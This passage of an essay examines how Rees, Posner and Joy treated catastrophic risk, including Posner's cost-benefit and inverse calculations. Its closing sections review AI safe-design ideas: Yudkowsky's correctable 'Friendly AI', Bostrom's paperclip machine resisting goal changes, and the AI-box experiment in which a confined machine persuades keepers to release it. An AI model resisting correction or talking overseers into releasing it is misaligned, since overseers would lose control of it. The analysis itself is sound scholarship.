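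In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Society, Rees (2019) again said that many experts wanted guidelines for AI, and again cited Brooks on the other side. He thought it undecided whether robots would become superhuman or remain "idiot savants". His most definite proposal was that governments should redistribute the wealth that automation creates and use it to employ many more people, with better pay and status, to care for the old, the young and the sick. He also predicted that governments would take a stringent and precautionary attitude to biotechnology, and even restrain some experiments. He made no such prediction for AI, and in these texts he did not ask its developers for the kind of safety case that he had thought physicists should make before starting a collider.

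## Cost-benefit analysis of extinction: Posner's case for regulation

Rees wanted people to weigh an unlikely disaster against an unlikely benefit, but unlike Posner, he gave neither a money value. Cost-benefit analysis compares the money value of a measure's expected gains with that of its expected costs. Posner had spent much of his career applying it to law, and in *Catastrophe* he applied it to human extinction. He did not carry out the calculation for intelligent machines, though his method makes it easy.

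### The price of a life

Economists estimate the value of a life from how much money people accept for taking a small extra risk of death. If workers demand $700 more a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death, then 10,000 such workers together receive $7 million for the one death expected among them. According to Stone, Posner put the average result of such studies at about $7 million, in a range from $4 million to $9 million.

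Governments have been much less consistent. Posner found official figures ranging from $100,000 for a death caused by an unvented space heater to $92 billion for one caused by weedkillers in drinking water.

Posner valued each life lost to extinction at $50,000, far below the $7 million figure, for two reasons. The studies covered wealthy countries, where people can afford to pay more for safety. The risks he had in mind were also smaller than any in the studies, and he thought people's concern shrinks faster than the risk does. He argued this partly from Russian roulette. If the price of a risk rose in proportion to the risk, someone who accepted $7,000 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of death would play with one bullet in six chambers for about $1.17 million, but hardly anyone would. The price therefore climbs faster than the risk when the risk is large, and Posner supposed that it also falls faster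 when the risk is tiny.

Parson found this unconvincing. In the standard models, the price per unit of risk rises at high risks but levels off below about 1 in 1,000, so the roulette example is no guide to a risk of one in ten million. Nobody has measured how people value such tiny risks, and it would be hard to do because the sums are too small. At $5 million a life, a person would pay 50 cents to remove a 1 in 10 million chance of death, and at Posner's $50,000, half a cent. People also don't always ignore small risks, and often exaggerate those that are unfamiliar, dreaded or beyond their control, as an attack by superintelligent machines would be.

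### From one life to $600 trillion

About six billion people were alive in 2004. Valued at $50,000 each, their lives come to $300 trillion. To account for the people who would never be born, Posner doubled the population to 12 billion, which put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion.

The doubling was a crude compromise between two methods that he disliked. Economists usually discount future gains and losses, treating them as worth less the later they come, which makes distant generations practically worthless. At a discount rate of 5 percent, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. The opposite method counts everybody equally until the Sun destroys the Earth. Posner cites the physicist Adrian Kent, who put the number of people who might live in that time at 100 quadrillion. At $50,000 each, their lives would be worth about eight million times Posner's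 total. A risk of 1 in 10 million a year would then cost $500 trillion a year, roughly ten times what the whole world produced in 2004, and no experiment could justify it.

Posner conceded that it was unclear how much people should care about their remote descendants. He therefore chose, rather than derived, the weight given to future people in his $600 trillion figure. Rees, who leaned toward counting the unborn, would presumably have thought it far too low.

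Stone also suggested that if everybody died at once without warning, there might be no cost at all, because nobody would be left to bear the loss. This misunderstands the $600 trillion figure, which adds up what people alive now would pay to avoid the risk. Multiplying it by the probability of the disaster gives the expected cost, which living people bear while the disaster is still only possible.

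### The collider calculation

At a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected cost of extinction is $600 trillion divided by 10 million, or $60 million a year. That is one cent for each of the six billion people alive at the time, half for their own lives and half for their descendants'.

Posner used this figure to judge whether the strangelet danger justified closing Brookhaven's collider. In Stone's account of the calculation, the machine cost $600 million to build and about $130 million a year to run for ten years. Posner discounted future sums at 3 percent, which brought the running costs to $1.1 billion and the total to $1.7 billion. He assumed benefits of $250 million a year, or a total of $2.1 billion after discounting. Without any risk of disaster, the collider was worth $400 million more than it cost.

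The risk of extinction, valued at $60 million a year for ten years, adds about $500 million after discounting. This raises the total cost to $2.2 billion, $100 million more than the benefits. Posner concluded that the laboratory should close the collider, at least for a time.

Small changes in the numbers can reverse Posner's conclusion. With his other figures unchanged, the collider breaks even at a risk of about 1 in 13 million a year, only slightly below the 1 in 10 million he assumed. Parson found that Posner had chosen his figure from between the estimates of the two safety reviews, and that he had used an early draft of the Brookhaven review, which gave 1 in 5 million, while the final version gave 1 in 500,000. At that final figure, the expected cost would be $1.2 billion a year, which would clearly justify closing the machine. At the European review's 1 in 500 million, it would be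 $1.2 million a year, and the risk would hardly matter. Both reviews gave only upper limits, so neither supplied the probability Posner needed.

The calculation also counts the $600 million that Brookhaven had already spent when Posner wrote, which closing the collider could not recover. For the years ahead alone, the annual benefits would be $250 million, against $130 million in running costs and $60 million in risk, which favours keeping the collider open. Posner's case for closure is stronger if the benefits are lower. As Parson points out, Posner later said that they might be close to zero, or even negative, which would make the collider a bad investment whatever the risk.

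Brookhaven also planned an upgrade that would allow up to forty times as many collisions. Posner admitted he could not estimate its costs and benefits well enough for an ordinary comparison. He instead used what he called the tolerable-windows approach, which looks for a range of precautions that are neither grossly inadequate nor grossly excessive. As a precaution, he thought the laboratory should postpone the upgrade to give physicists time for more research, which could end the delay.

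### Working backwards from spending

Nobody knows the probability of most catastrophes, so Posner used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. If people spend the right amount on avoiding a disaster, their spending should roughly equal its probability times the loss it would cause. Dividing present spending by that loss therefore gives the probability at which the spending would be right. Anyone who believes the real probability is much higher should want to spend more.

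Parson traces the idea to a negligence rule that Judge Learned Hand laid down in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Hand held that an owner is at fault for failing to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm.

The method works best for asteroids. Governments were spending $3.9 million a year to look for dangerous ones. Posner valued lives at $2 million for this purpose, since the risk was larger than that of a collider accident, so an impact that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. The spending was right only if such an impact had a yearly probability of about 1 in 770 million. A British task force had put the probability at 1 in 250,000, roughly 3,000 times higher. Astronomers can count asteroids and craters, so both sides of this comparison rest on solid evidence.

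For a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million Americans, Posner assumed a loss of $1 quadrillion against spending of $2 billion a year, which implies a risk of 1 in 500,000. Bailey objected that Posner had counted only research and monitoring aimed directly at such attacks, when intelligence work, military action and ordinary medical research also protect people. Bailey guessed that, with these included, current spending matched a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. That would count $100 billion to $1 trillion a year as protection against a plague, which is generous. But he was right that the result depends on which budgets one includes, and Posner gave no rule for choosing them.

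Posner's global warming estimate shows how easily the method can go wrong. He divided $1.7 billion of yearly spending by a loss of about $67 trillion from abrupt warming and published an implied risk of 1 in 388,000, but the correct figure is 1 in 39,000. According to Bailey, Posner was still using the wrong figure when he lectured in Washington in 2005. Parson corrected the arithmetic, added spending on energy technology that Posner had omitted, and assumed that the disaster would come some decades later. This gave a risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, within the range that experts thought plausible. On those figures, spending might have been about right.

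Parson's most important objection is to the comparison itself. The total expected loss does not determine how much to spend, because that depends on how much the next dollar reduces the risk. The right amount to spend on prevention is zero if no available measure can prevent the disaster, however terrible the loss, and only the price of the measure if a cheap one can prevent it entirely.

Let E be the spending, L the loss, and P the probability, which falls as spending rises according to P = k × E^(−a). The exponent a measures how strongly the risk responds to spending, so if a is 0.1, spending 10 percent more cuts the risk by about 1 percent. The best level of spending minimizes E + P × L, which happens when E = a × P × L. Posner's rule, E = P × L, is correct only if a equals 1. If a is 0.1, the right budget is a tenth of what his rule suggests. Parson was willing to forgive this error as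 long as Posner used the rule only for rough comparisons between very different numbers.

### An illustration for AI

Posner did not run his inverse calculation for intelligent machines, but invented figures can illustrate it. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on preventing human extinction by AI. Dividing that by $600 trillion gives a probability of about 1 in 60 million a year, or about 1 in 2 million over thirty years.

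This calculation is useful for testing whether a person's views are consistent. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 should put its expected cost at $60 billion a year, 6,000 times the assumed spending, and cannot sensibly call the budget adequate without also believing that more money would do very little good. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a billion should put the cost at $600,000 a year and regard even $10 million as excessive. Both have to state a belief they might otherwise leave vague, but the calculation gives neither a reason to change it.

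The loss also depends on the probability that the calculation is meant to find. Posner used $50,000 a life only for extremely small risks, and moved to $2 million for an asteroid strike because it was likelier. If AI turned out to be much more dangerous than 1 in 60 million, his own practice would require him to value each life more highly, which would increase the loss. At $7 million for each of his 12 billion people, the same $10 million would imply a risk of only 1 in 8.4 billion. The low value therefore makes the illustration conservative, since a higher one would make the budget look even smaller relative to the danger.

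Posner's method also has a difficulty with timing. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) insisted on comparing each year's spending with that year's expected loss. His example was a tsunami that kills 250,000 people about once a century, an average of 2,500 deaths a year, which a society can set against the yearly cost of warning systems. Tsunamis recur at some average rate, but a superintelligent machine would pose no danger until somebody could build one and perhaps a great deal in the year it arrived. Most of the spending would have to come beforehand, when the yearly risk was still close to zero and the comparison would justify spending almost nothing.

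Spending on prevention may not be the main sacrifice that safety requires. A company that delays a product or gives up a profitable line of research makes people safer without spending anything, and the calculation leaves this out. Parson made a similar point about the collider, where the only evident way to reduce the risk was to stop or restrict the research.

### Why Posner put machines aside

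As Parson noted, Posner set superintelligent machines aside because they seemed decades away, and he treated nanotechnology the same way. He knew about the danger of self-copying nanomachines but thought people had plenty of time to learn more and respond. He also noted that researchers had already drawn up guidelines against powering such machines with natural energy sources such as sunlight.

Posner sounds somewhat more worried in his own remarks on robots. Stone reports that he compared them to genetically modified salmon, which might escape and crowd out the native fish. He also pointed to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He reasoned that since chess is a model of war, robots several generations from now might defeat any nation. He thought the obstacle was software and that hardware would be easier. Stone disagreed about software,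 citing Alan Turing's argument that a computer could reproduce whatever in the brain is relevant to thought, and thought machines might match the human mind sooner than Posner expected. Progress in the two decades since has favoured Stone on this point, though machines have improved largely by learning from data, whereas Stone seems to have expected programmers to write down how the mind works.

Stone was also right that chess is a poor model of war, because both players can see the whole board. He thought poker was a closer model, and noted that programs were still far from challenging an expert at it. Poker programs have since beaten leading professionals.

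The publisher's description of Posner's book, as reproduced by Labyrinth Books, names conquest by superintelligent robots as a possible extinction event that warrants "serious thought about assessment and prevention". But Posner discusses such machines for only a few pages and doesn't estimate the cost or probability of the risk.

The reason must have been that Posner thought people could act later. He opened his last chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, by arguing that although nobody knew how great the danger was, it would be greater in several decades, and so there was "time to prepare". A missing probability cannot be the reason, because he had none for abrupt warming or bioterrorism either, and in both cases he worked backwards from spending. Discounting doesn't explain it, because at his rate of 3 percent a loss of $600 trillion in 2040 was still worth about $207 trillion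 in 2004. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss had an expected cost of about $207 billion, far more than he assigned to the collider.

In the passage that MIRI quotes, however, he wrote that technology causes the risk of scientific accidents, AI among them, and that slowing technology "may therefore be the right response". The two statements are compatible, because slowing technology would give people more time, and having time makes it possible to slow down before an emergency. But expecting the danger to be decades away does not show that people have enough time, which also depends on how long the preparations take. A law student starting in 2005 might become a senior judge in the 2030s, so Posner's plan to train lawyers in science would take about as long as he thought the robots might take.

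Posner seems to have understood this, since his next sentence was "But we must begin." For asteroids, he proposed beginning with more telescopes and research into changing their orbits, but he named no first step for superintelligent machines.

Posner also had a general reason for accepting slower progress, which Parson describes as a modest version of the precautionary principle. He argued that people in rich countries are not much happier than people who are less rich, and that they buy many things only to keep up with their neighbours. Getting richer would therefore add little to their welfare and seldom justify a larger risk of catastrophe. Joy made a similar argument about material needs, and Posner's is just as unlikely to persuade people who are sick.

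### Posner's institutions

Posner tied most of his remedies to particular dangers, but he also proposed a centre to assess catastrophic risks in general and a federal agency to review scientific projects that might cause a catastrophe. Because Brookhaven had chosen its own reviewers, he wanted neutral experts to compare the costs and benefits before anyone paid for an upgrade.

Both proposals extend naturally to AI. A centre for catastrophic risks could hardly ignore a danger that Posner had listed, and the reviews were meant for scientific accidents, of which he counted AI as a source. But the reviews suited the collider much better, because Brookhaven had to ask the government for money before upgrading it, whereas an AI company can improve its systems every week with its own money. To review that work in the same way, an agency would need the power to license it, which was not necessary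 for the collider.

Posner's best-developed remedy for global warming was a tax on greenhouse-gas emissions. He expected it to cut emissions only a little at first, because people cannot quickly replace cars or power stations, but to give companies a strong reason to invent cleaner energy. He also wanted an international environmental protection agency under the United Nations. Neither proposal was about machines, and a tax on dangerous AI would work the same way only if officials could measure the danger in each system, as they can measure tonnes of carbon dioxide.

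Stone doubted that the environmental agency would accomplish much, since no higher sovereign could enforce its decisions against the United States. He thought California's rules on car emissions might do more, because carmakers might find it cheaper to build every car to the strictest standard than to make two versions. The same could happen with AI if developers found it easier to follow one strict jurisdiction's rules everywhere than to keep a separate system for that jurisdiction.

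Posner offered the most detailed international plan for biological weapons. An agency would set security standards for laboratories, keep dangerous people away from lethal germs and the training to use them, and regulate what researchers publish. He thought one country acting alone would fail because the research would move elsewhere. That argument applies equally to AI, and the plan would be a plausible model for controlling it, but Posner did not suggest using it that way.

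Mises Daily reports that Posner thought people might have to get used to comprehensive surveillance to counter terrorism, and that he would not rule out extreme police measures, possibly including punishing terrorists' families. Surveillance aimed at malicious people could help against somebody who meant to build a dangerous machine, but it would not detect well-meaning engineers building one by mistake, which was the danger Posner saw in carelessly programmed robots.

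Posner also wanted to reform the legal profession, and these reforms come closest to a remedy for AI, because Stone presents them as part of Posner's answer to it. Law students would have to show proficiency in a natural science. A special court would hear scientific cases without a jury. Its judges would have some scientific training and would discuss the evidence around a table with neutral scientists. Posner's model was competition law, where many lawyers know enough economics to work with economists.

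Stone noticed that Posner had earlier wanted to shorten law school to two years and had not calculated the cost of adding science to it. A more serious limitation of his proposal is that courts mostly act after something has gone wrong, and nobody can sue after an extinction. Judges can forbid an activity in advance, though, and then their understanding of science matters. In 2008 two opponents of Europe's new Large Hadron Collider asked a federal court in Hawaii to stop it, but the judge dismissed the case because the court had no jurisdiction, as a scientifically trained judge would also have had to do.

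By 2026 governments had adopted Posner's risk assessment for AI and a mild form of his project review. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside asteroids and pandemics for the US Department of Homeland Security, to help it carry out an act of Congress. The European Union and California required developers of the most powerful models to assess severe risks themselves. Neither taxed dangerous AI work, and no international agency had the power to inspect it.

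### The reviewers

The philosopher Peter Singer, quoted by Powell's, advised readers to take Posner's message seriously. Most other reviewers accepted the dangers he described but disputed his arithmetic. Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor at Georgetown, thought that the book contained two books. *Cost-benefit has its limits* (2005), from the Center for Effective Government, quotes her praise for one, about catastrophic risks and the limits of current methods for handling them. She found the other "very disappointing" because it held on to the method that the first had undermined. Posner had made his calculations despite admitting that probabilities were unknowable, that benefits were hard to calculate and that people disagreed about the value of the future.

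Posner could answer that he had never claimed the ordinary method was enough. Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* announced his Washington lecture as an account of how analysts must modify the method to use it for catastrophes. But his modifications were the reduced value of life, which Parson rejected, and the inverse calculation, which can at best show whether to spend more or less. For AI, even that depends on a guess about the probability, so Heinzerling's criticism is hard to answer.

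In *Thinking about the indeterminate*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked how Posner could know that people were doing too little about some risks and too much about others if nobody knew how big the risks were. The inverse calculation partly answers him, because it can show that a risk is more probable than a tiny budget implies even when the exact probability is unknown. This works for asteroids, where the two probabilities differ by a factor of 3,000 and astronomers have records, but not for superintelligent machines, where experts' estimates of the risk differ by more than that.

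Fischhoff credited Posner with looking at many improbable disasters together. Perhaps 1 car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about 1 American in 100 dies in traffic. Similarly, several risks that each seem negligible may together deserve attention, which is a reason to include AI even in a list where it ranks low. Fischhoff criticized Posner's use of psychology, Fischhoff's own field, for giving equal weight to sources of very different quality. He also thought a cynic might expect scientists to like a science court, since they would settle disputes by the methods they know best.

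The reviewer in Mises Daily called the $600 trillion an unintentional reductio ad absurdum of law and economics. He objected that Posner answered every catastrophe with more state power, though states had killed at least 170 million of their own people in the twentieth century. The state had even created the collider's danger, because the Department of Energy owned the machine and no private company had much reason to build one, so there would be no risk without public money.

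This is a reasonable argument about colliders, but it does not carry over to AI, because private companies build the most capable systems and expect to profit from them. The reviewer's view of private projects is also stricter than Posner's. The reviewer asked whether anyone should be free to subject the Earth to a 1 in 100 billion chance of destruction, and answered in a note that probably nobody should, since no one could confine the harm to people who had agreed to it. If extinction is valued at $600 trillion, that chance has an expected cost of $6,000, and Posner's method would allow the experiment for any larger benefit.

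Parson thought that cost-benefit analysis suited some catastrophes and not others. It works for deciding how much to spend on telescopes or clean energy, where the aim is to buy safety at a reasonable price. But the collider and bioterrorism raise questions about what kind of society people want, how much they value knowledge, and how much liberty they will give up for security. Everybody has to live with the same answer, and adding up what each person would pay doesn't produce it. Parson noted that Posner himself abandoned the framework for bioterrorism and relied on other arguments.

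The decision whether to build superintelligent machines resembles the collider and bioterrorism cases in this respect. People who would welcome robots as successors and people who would dread them disagree about whether human extinction would be a loss, and assigning a dollar value to each life cannot settle that disagreement. Cost-benefit analysis still works for narrower decisions, such as how much a government should spend on testing a system it has already decided to allow.

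### Paying to keep options open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Cass Sunstein, a law professor and then Posner's colleague at Chicago, proposed a way for regulators to act before the probabilities are known. When a harm may be irreversible and they expect to learn more about it, he argued, they should be willing to pay extra to keep their options open, much as an investor pays for the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. He also argued that regulators should weigh even unlikely catastrophes by their expected cost, and then be prepared to pay for an additional margin of safety, as people do when they insure a house.

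An example with invented numbers shows how the option works. Suppose that a new AI system is worth $100 billion if it is safe, but has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and causing $5 trillion of irreversible damage. If its developer releases it now, the expected gain is 99 percent of $100 billion minus 1 percent of $5 trillion, or $49 billion. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal for certain whether the system is dangerous, and that the delay would cost $10 billion. The developer would release the system only if it was safe, so the expected gain would be $99 billion minus $10 billion, or $89 billion. Society should be willing to pay up to $50 billion to find out first.

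The advantage of waiting disappears if the damage is reversible. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous system and repair everything for $50 billion, releasing it at once would be worth about $98.5 billion, and waiting would be a waste. The advantage also disappears if the developer learns nothing from the tests, because the year's delay then costs $10 billion without reducing the danger. Posner's time to prepare likewise has value only if people learn something useful from it.

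Sunstein recognised that precautions can be irreversible too. A society cannot spend the same money on two dangers, and patients who die while a medicine is delayed never benefit from it. In the example, the delay costs $10 billion, but a regulator would have to estimate that cost as carefully as the danger, and both estimates would be guesses for a technology that does not yet exist.

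## Safe design before the first machine: how far the three authors asked for it

Sunstein's option to wait can keep a dangerous system out of use, but somebody still has to work out how to build a safe one. Although Joy, Rees and Posner all wanted people to act before a catastrophe, most of what they wrote supports something weaker than pre-emptive design, in which builders settle a machine's goals or limits before they switch it on.

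### Irreversible harm, lack of warning and design

People who ask for a safe design before the first superintelligent machine is built usually think the harm would be irreversible and would come without enough warning for people to react. They also think the remedy lies in the machine's design, which therefore has to work the first time.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A large asteroid could do irreversible harm, but astronomers might see it coming decades ahead. An earthquake gives almost no warning, yet people rebuild the city. A bridge's safety depends on its design, but when one collapses, engineers study the wreckage and design the next one better.

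Even if a harm is both irreversible and sudden, safe design may not be the remedy. An engineered plague might kill most of humanity before doctors identified it, but people would respond by trying to stop anyone from making it, not by trying to design a safer one. The argument for designing machines safely also assumes that somebody will build the machine, because it is worth having or because nobody can prevent it, and that its builders can choose how it will behave. Someone who rejects the first assumption can oppose building the machine, while someone who rejects the second cannot hope for a safe design.

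Getting a design right the first time is also much harder than getting it right eventually. Suppose a design offers ten independent opportunities for a fatal mistake, and its builders have a 95 percent chance of avoiding each one. The chance of avoiding all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent. That would be a respectable start for an ordinary machine, because failed prototypes would expose the remaining mistakes. But if the first failure kills everyone, the chance of extinction is about 40 percent. To cut that to 1 percent, the builders would need a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding each mistake.

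### Joy's last chance

Joy believed that people might act too late to recover. He quoted Churchill's joke that Americans always do the right thing after they have examined every alternative. This time, he wrote, people needed more foresight, because if they left the right choice until last they might "lose the chance to do it at all".

Joy had more than one kind of irreversibility in mind. People cannot take knowledge back once they have published it. An arms race over GNR would be very hard to end once begun, as the nuclear arms race had been. And an accident with self-copying nanomachines might destroy the living world people depend on.

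Only the last of these is a physical harm, and Robert Park of the University of Maryland doubted it. In *End of the world?*, his review of Rees's book in Issues in Science and Technology, he pointed out that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves. They have not covered the Earth because they stop multiplying when the local food runs out, and they have no legs or wings to take them elsewhere. Park put the threat from gray goo at zero. That is too confident, since a nanomachine might use materials that bacteria can't, but his argument makes a local outbreak much more likely than a global one. The argument does not apply to intelligent robots, which could go and look for more supplies.

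Joy's most quoted warning is that "the last chance to assert control" was rapidly approaching. He had just written that people were entering the new century with no plan, no control and no brakes. He meant control over which technologies people develop, and he was arguing for relinquishment. Today, control of AI usually means the ability to direct or correct a running machine, so the warning can seem to anticipate that later concern when read out of context.

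Joy also called this last chance "the fail-safe point". The term came from the Cold War, when American bombers flew to a fixed point and turned back unless ordered to attack. Joy's situation was the reverse, because companies would keep developing the technologies unless somebody ordered them to stop.

### How sudden it would be

Joy argued that uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly because the last step towards it might be small. The last step in the Manhattan Project, by contrast, was large and difficult. If the step was small, he thought, the breakthrough would surprise people as the cloning of a mammal had.

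The cloning example shows only that a capability can arrive suddenly. Dolly the sheep was seven months old when scientists announced her birth in 1997, and governments then had time to pass laws against cloning human beings. Harm would be sudden only if people also had little time to respond after the breakthrough. A replicator might well leave little time, because it multiplies, but a robot that needs factories and supply chains to copy itself would leave more.

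Other passages in the essay weaken the claim that there would be no warning. Joy wrote that there had been clear warnings for years about what widespread knowledge of GNR could do, but that hardly anyone had publicised them. He also described great power, and great danger, building up through small advances that each seemed sensible. In both passages people have evidence of danger and fail to act on it. That is more hopeful than having no evidence, since a government that paid attention could still act in time.

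### Why Joy didn't rely on design

Joy had struggled for years to write reliable software, and this led him to think that people tend to "overestimate our design abilities". He thought it more than likely that the robotic future would turn out worse than its enthusiasts imagined. His grandmother, a nurse for almost 70 years, had distrusted the overuse of antibiotics, and he thought she would have found it arrogant to design a robotic "replacement species" when people had so much trouble making relatively simple things work.

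Commercial software is perhaps an unfair test, because customers tolerate its failures and companies repair it after they sell it. Engineers make aircraft software far more reliable by spending much more on checking it. But they also rely on decades of accident investigations, and the builders of a first superintelligent machine might not survive an accident to learn from it. So on balance, the comparison with aircraft supports Joy's doubts.

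Joy also mentioned robots that mutate to escape their creators' ethical constraints, though he was describing familiar science fiction, such as the Borg in *Star Trek*, and not making a prediction. The idea still shows a real difficulty with relying on design, since a constraint that works in the first robot must also survive in its copies. If the constraint slows how fast the robots multiply, copies that lose it will tend to spread faster than the rest. Software gives designers an advantage because a machine can check a digital copy exactly against the original, whereas living things cannot check their genes so thoroughly.

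The essay's only rules for robot behaviour are in a note, where Joy sets out the Three Laws of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950):

1. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
2. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law.
3. It must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the others.

Joy gave no opinion on whether the laws would work. Asimov's own stories are grounds for doubt, since in many of them robots follow the laws and still cause trouble. In the last story of *I, Robot*, the machines that run the world economy decide that they must make humanity's most important decisions to protect it from harm, and they quietly do so. This is the loss of control that Kaczynski described, but caused by a safety rule. Joy had read the book as a teenager, but *Star Trek* was what stayed with him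 from those years. He wrote that "ethical humans, not robots" dominated its future.

Joy attached the note on Asimov to Moravec's proposal for laws decreeing that the robot industries be "nice". In Asimov's stories, the makers build the laws into every robot's brain, so the robots cannot choose to break them. Moravec's are ordinary laws, which a company can break if nobody catches it, and they work only as long as the government is strong enough to punish the company. Moravec expected robots to succeed humanity eventually, so the protection he described would probably be temporary. Joy presented the proposal as part of a "textbook dystopia" but didn't argue against it.

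Joy came closer to discussing safe design when he reread Drexler, whose safeguards for nanomachines now seemed naive to him. At the end of the essay he wrote that "we must do more thinking up front" if people were to avoid the shock the atomic scientists had felt. He wanted people to think about whether to go ahead. The quoted words could also mean designing safer machines, but he had just been writing about scientists' personal responsibility and the danger of moving too fast. His opposition to building the machines was reasonable, given that he thought a mistake might be final and doubted that people could avoid mistakes.

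### Posner's "unless carefully programmed"

Posner's remark on design is a single clause, "unless carefully programmed". In the sentences that MIRI quotes, it follows his point that a robot need not be conscious to be destructive. Posner uses it to explain that the danger from a machine with no feelings, and therefore no malice, would come from careless programming.

Posner's sentence describes what might happen without careful programming, but it does not imply that careful programming would be enough. Similarly, someone who warns that burglars may get in unless you lock the door is not promising that a lock will keep them out.

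Posner had most of the premises for arguing that the design must work the first time. He accepted that a computer would not stop at human-level intelligence. If so, it must be programmed carefully before it reaches that level, because afterwards the programmers would be trying to correct something more intelligent than themselves. He did not draw this conclusion in the sentences that MIRI quotes.

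Posner's fear that robots might reconsider their goals is also in tension with the clause. If a robot can abandon the goals its programmers gave it, careful programming protects people only until it does. He needed a reason to think that good goals would last.

Reviewers report nothing from the book that develops the clause further. Posner's proposed remedies, from the risk-assessment centre to the scientifically trained judges, would all act on people and institutions. MIRI, which has studied the design of safe AI for years, quoted Posner to show how much he agreed with its own view, and it would probably have quoted a fuller discussion of programming if the book had contained one. Posner thought there was time to prepare, which may explain why he gave the matter only a clause.

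### Rees in 2003

Rees believed that the harm could be irreversible, since he feared losing whatever might come after humanity as well as humanity itself. But the article he published just before his book contains nothing on designing machines to be safe, and the same seems to be true of the book. The chapter titles that come closest to remedies are "Perpetrators and palliatives" and "Slowing science down?", and neither suggests a discussion of machine design. Titles are weak evidence by themselves, but the remedies that reviewers report, such as surveillance and limits on research, also concerned people rather than machines.

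Park counted superintelligent computers among the main hazards in Rees's book, along with engineered pathogens and runaway nanomachines. He quoted Rees's advice to adopt "a circumspect attitude" toward innovations that carry even a small threat of catastrophe. The advice concerns whether to proceed, which people must decide before they can ask how to build a machine safely. Park thought the most important question in the book was who should make that decision.

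Rees said nothing about design because he most feared malicious loners. Safe design does little to stop someone who wants a weapon, because that person will remove the safeguards or never include them. It protects against mistakes by well-meaning builders. Rees worried about error too, but he did not suggest making his imagined doomsday machine harder to set off by mistake. He came close to asking for a means of control before the machine itself only in the 2017 talk, when he wanted developers to consider the order in which advances arrive.

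### Friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute that later became MIRI, had already made design the main subject of *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. He was writing about a machine that could rewrite and improve itself, and that its programmers might soon be unable to correct. He thought rules like Asimov's were the wrong approach because they assume that the machine has other aims and must be held back. He wanted the builders to create a machine whose own aims were good for people.

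Yudkowsky expected the programmers to make mistakes in describing those aims, and much of his design deals with this. The machine would take what its programmers told it as fallible evidence of what they meant. If they told it to eliminate disease but forgot to add that people must remain free to refuse treatment, a machine that took the instruction as final would treat everyone by force. A machine that took it as an imperfect description of a better goal would have a reason to ask first and to accept a correction. Yudkowsky also wanted the machine to slow down if it noticed itself improving unusually fast, so that its programmers could catch up.

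Yudkowsky's design would reduce the number of things programmers had to get right the first time. They could get many particular goals wrong as long as the machine remained willing to be corrected. But they would have to get that willingness right from the start, because nobody could correct a machine that lacked it. Yudkowsky had no working machine on which to test the design.

Joy, Rees and Posner asked for nothing like this. Joy asked scientists to refuse dangerous work, whereas Yudkowsky asked them to do it differently and told them which problem to solve. Yudkowsky also tried to explain what a careful programmer would do, which Posner's phrase "carefully programmed" leaves open.

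### Bostrom and the wrong goal

Bostrom reached a similar position by studying disasters that people could not learn from. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. People learned to handle earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error. Bostrom argued that this approach is "unworkable" for existential risks because nobody would be left to learn from the first one, so people must anticipate new dangers and accept the costs of preventing them. He also mentioned the controversy over Joy's essay, which had drawn attention to some of the same issues.

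One of his examples is a superintelligence that works as designed but whose programmers gave it a badly chosen goal. They might ask it to solve a mathematical problem, and it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Bostrom ranked this danger from AI fourth in a list of sudden disasters that might cause extinction, which he put in rough order of probability. Above it were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that someone might shut down. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but it shows that although he took AI very seriously in 2002, he did not think it the most likely cause of extinction.

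Bostrom also disagreed with Joy about the value of design in nanotechnology. He thought responsible engineers could make accidents with nanomachines extremely improbable. They could use the rare-ingredient safeguard that Drexler had recommended, avoid self-replication, seal the machines in closed environments, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He added that a military race might prevent engineers from taking such care, as it had with nuclear weapons, and he was much less confident about what governments would do with the technology.

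Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, then argued that the choice of a superintelligence's first top-level goal was "of the utmost importance". He thought the move from roughly human intelligence to superintelligence might be very fast, perhaps a matter of days. The resulting machine might have no rival and be able to stop anyone from interfering with its goal. He gave the example of a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change that goal and would turn the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

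Keeping such a machine on an isolated computer might not help, because the machine could persuade its keepers to let it out. Bostrom cited an informal experiment in which Yudkowsky played a confined machine and talked people into releasing him. Bostrom called the evidence preliminary, and it shows only that a clever person can sometimes win such an argument.

Bostrom also gave the argument missing from Posner's clause. A machine with a single top goal judges every option by how well it serves that goal, including the option of changing the goal. Someone who cares about you doesn't want to become a person who would hurt you, and a friendly machine would likewise avoid becoming unfriendly. A machine with a bad goal would keep it for the same reason, which is why the paperclip machine resists correction. If Bostrom was right, well-programmed robots were unlikely to reconsider their purpose,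 and Posner had more reason to fear badly programmed robots that would keep theirs.

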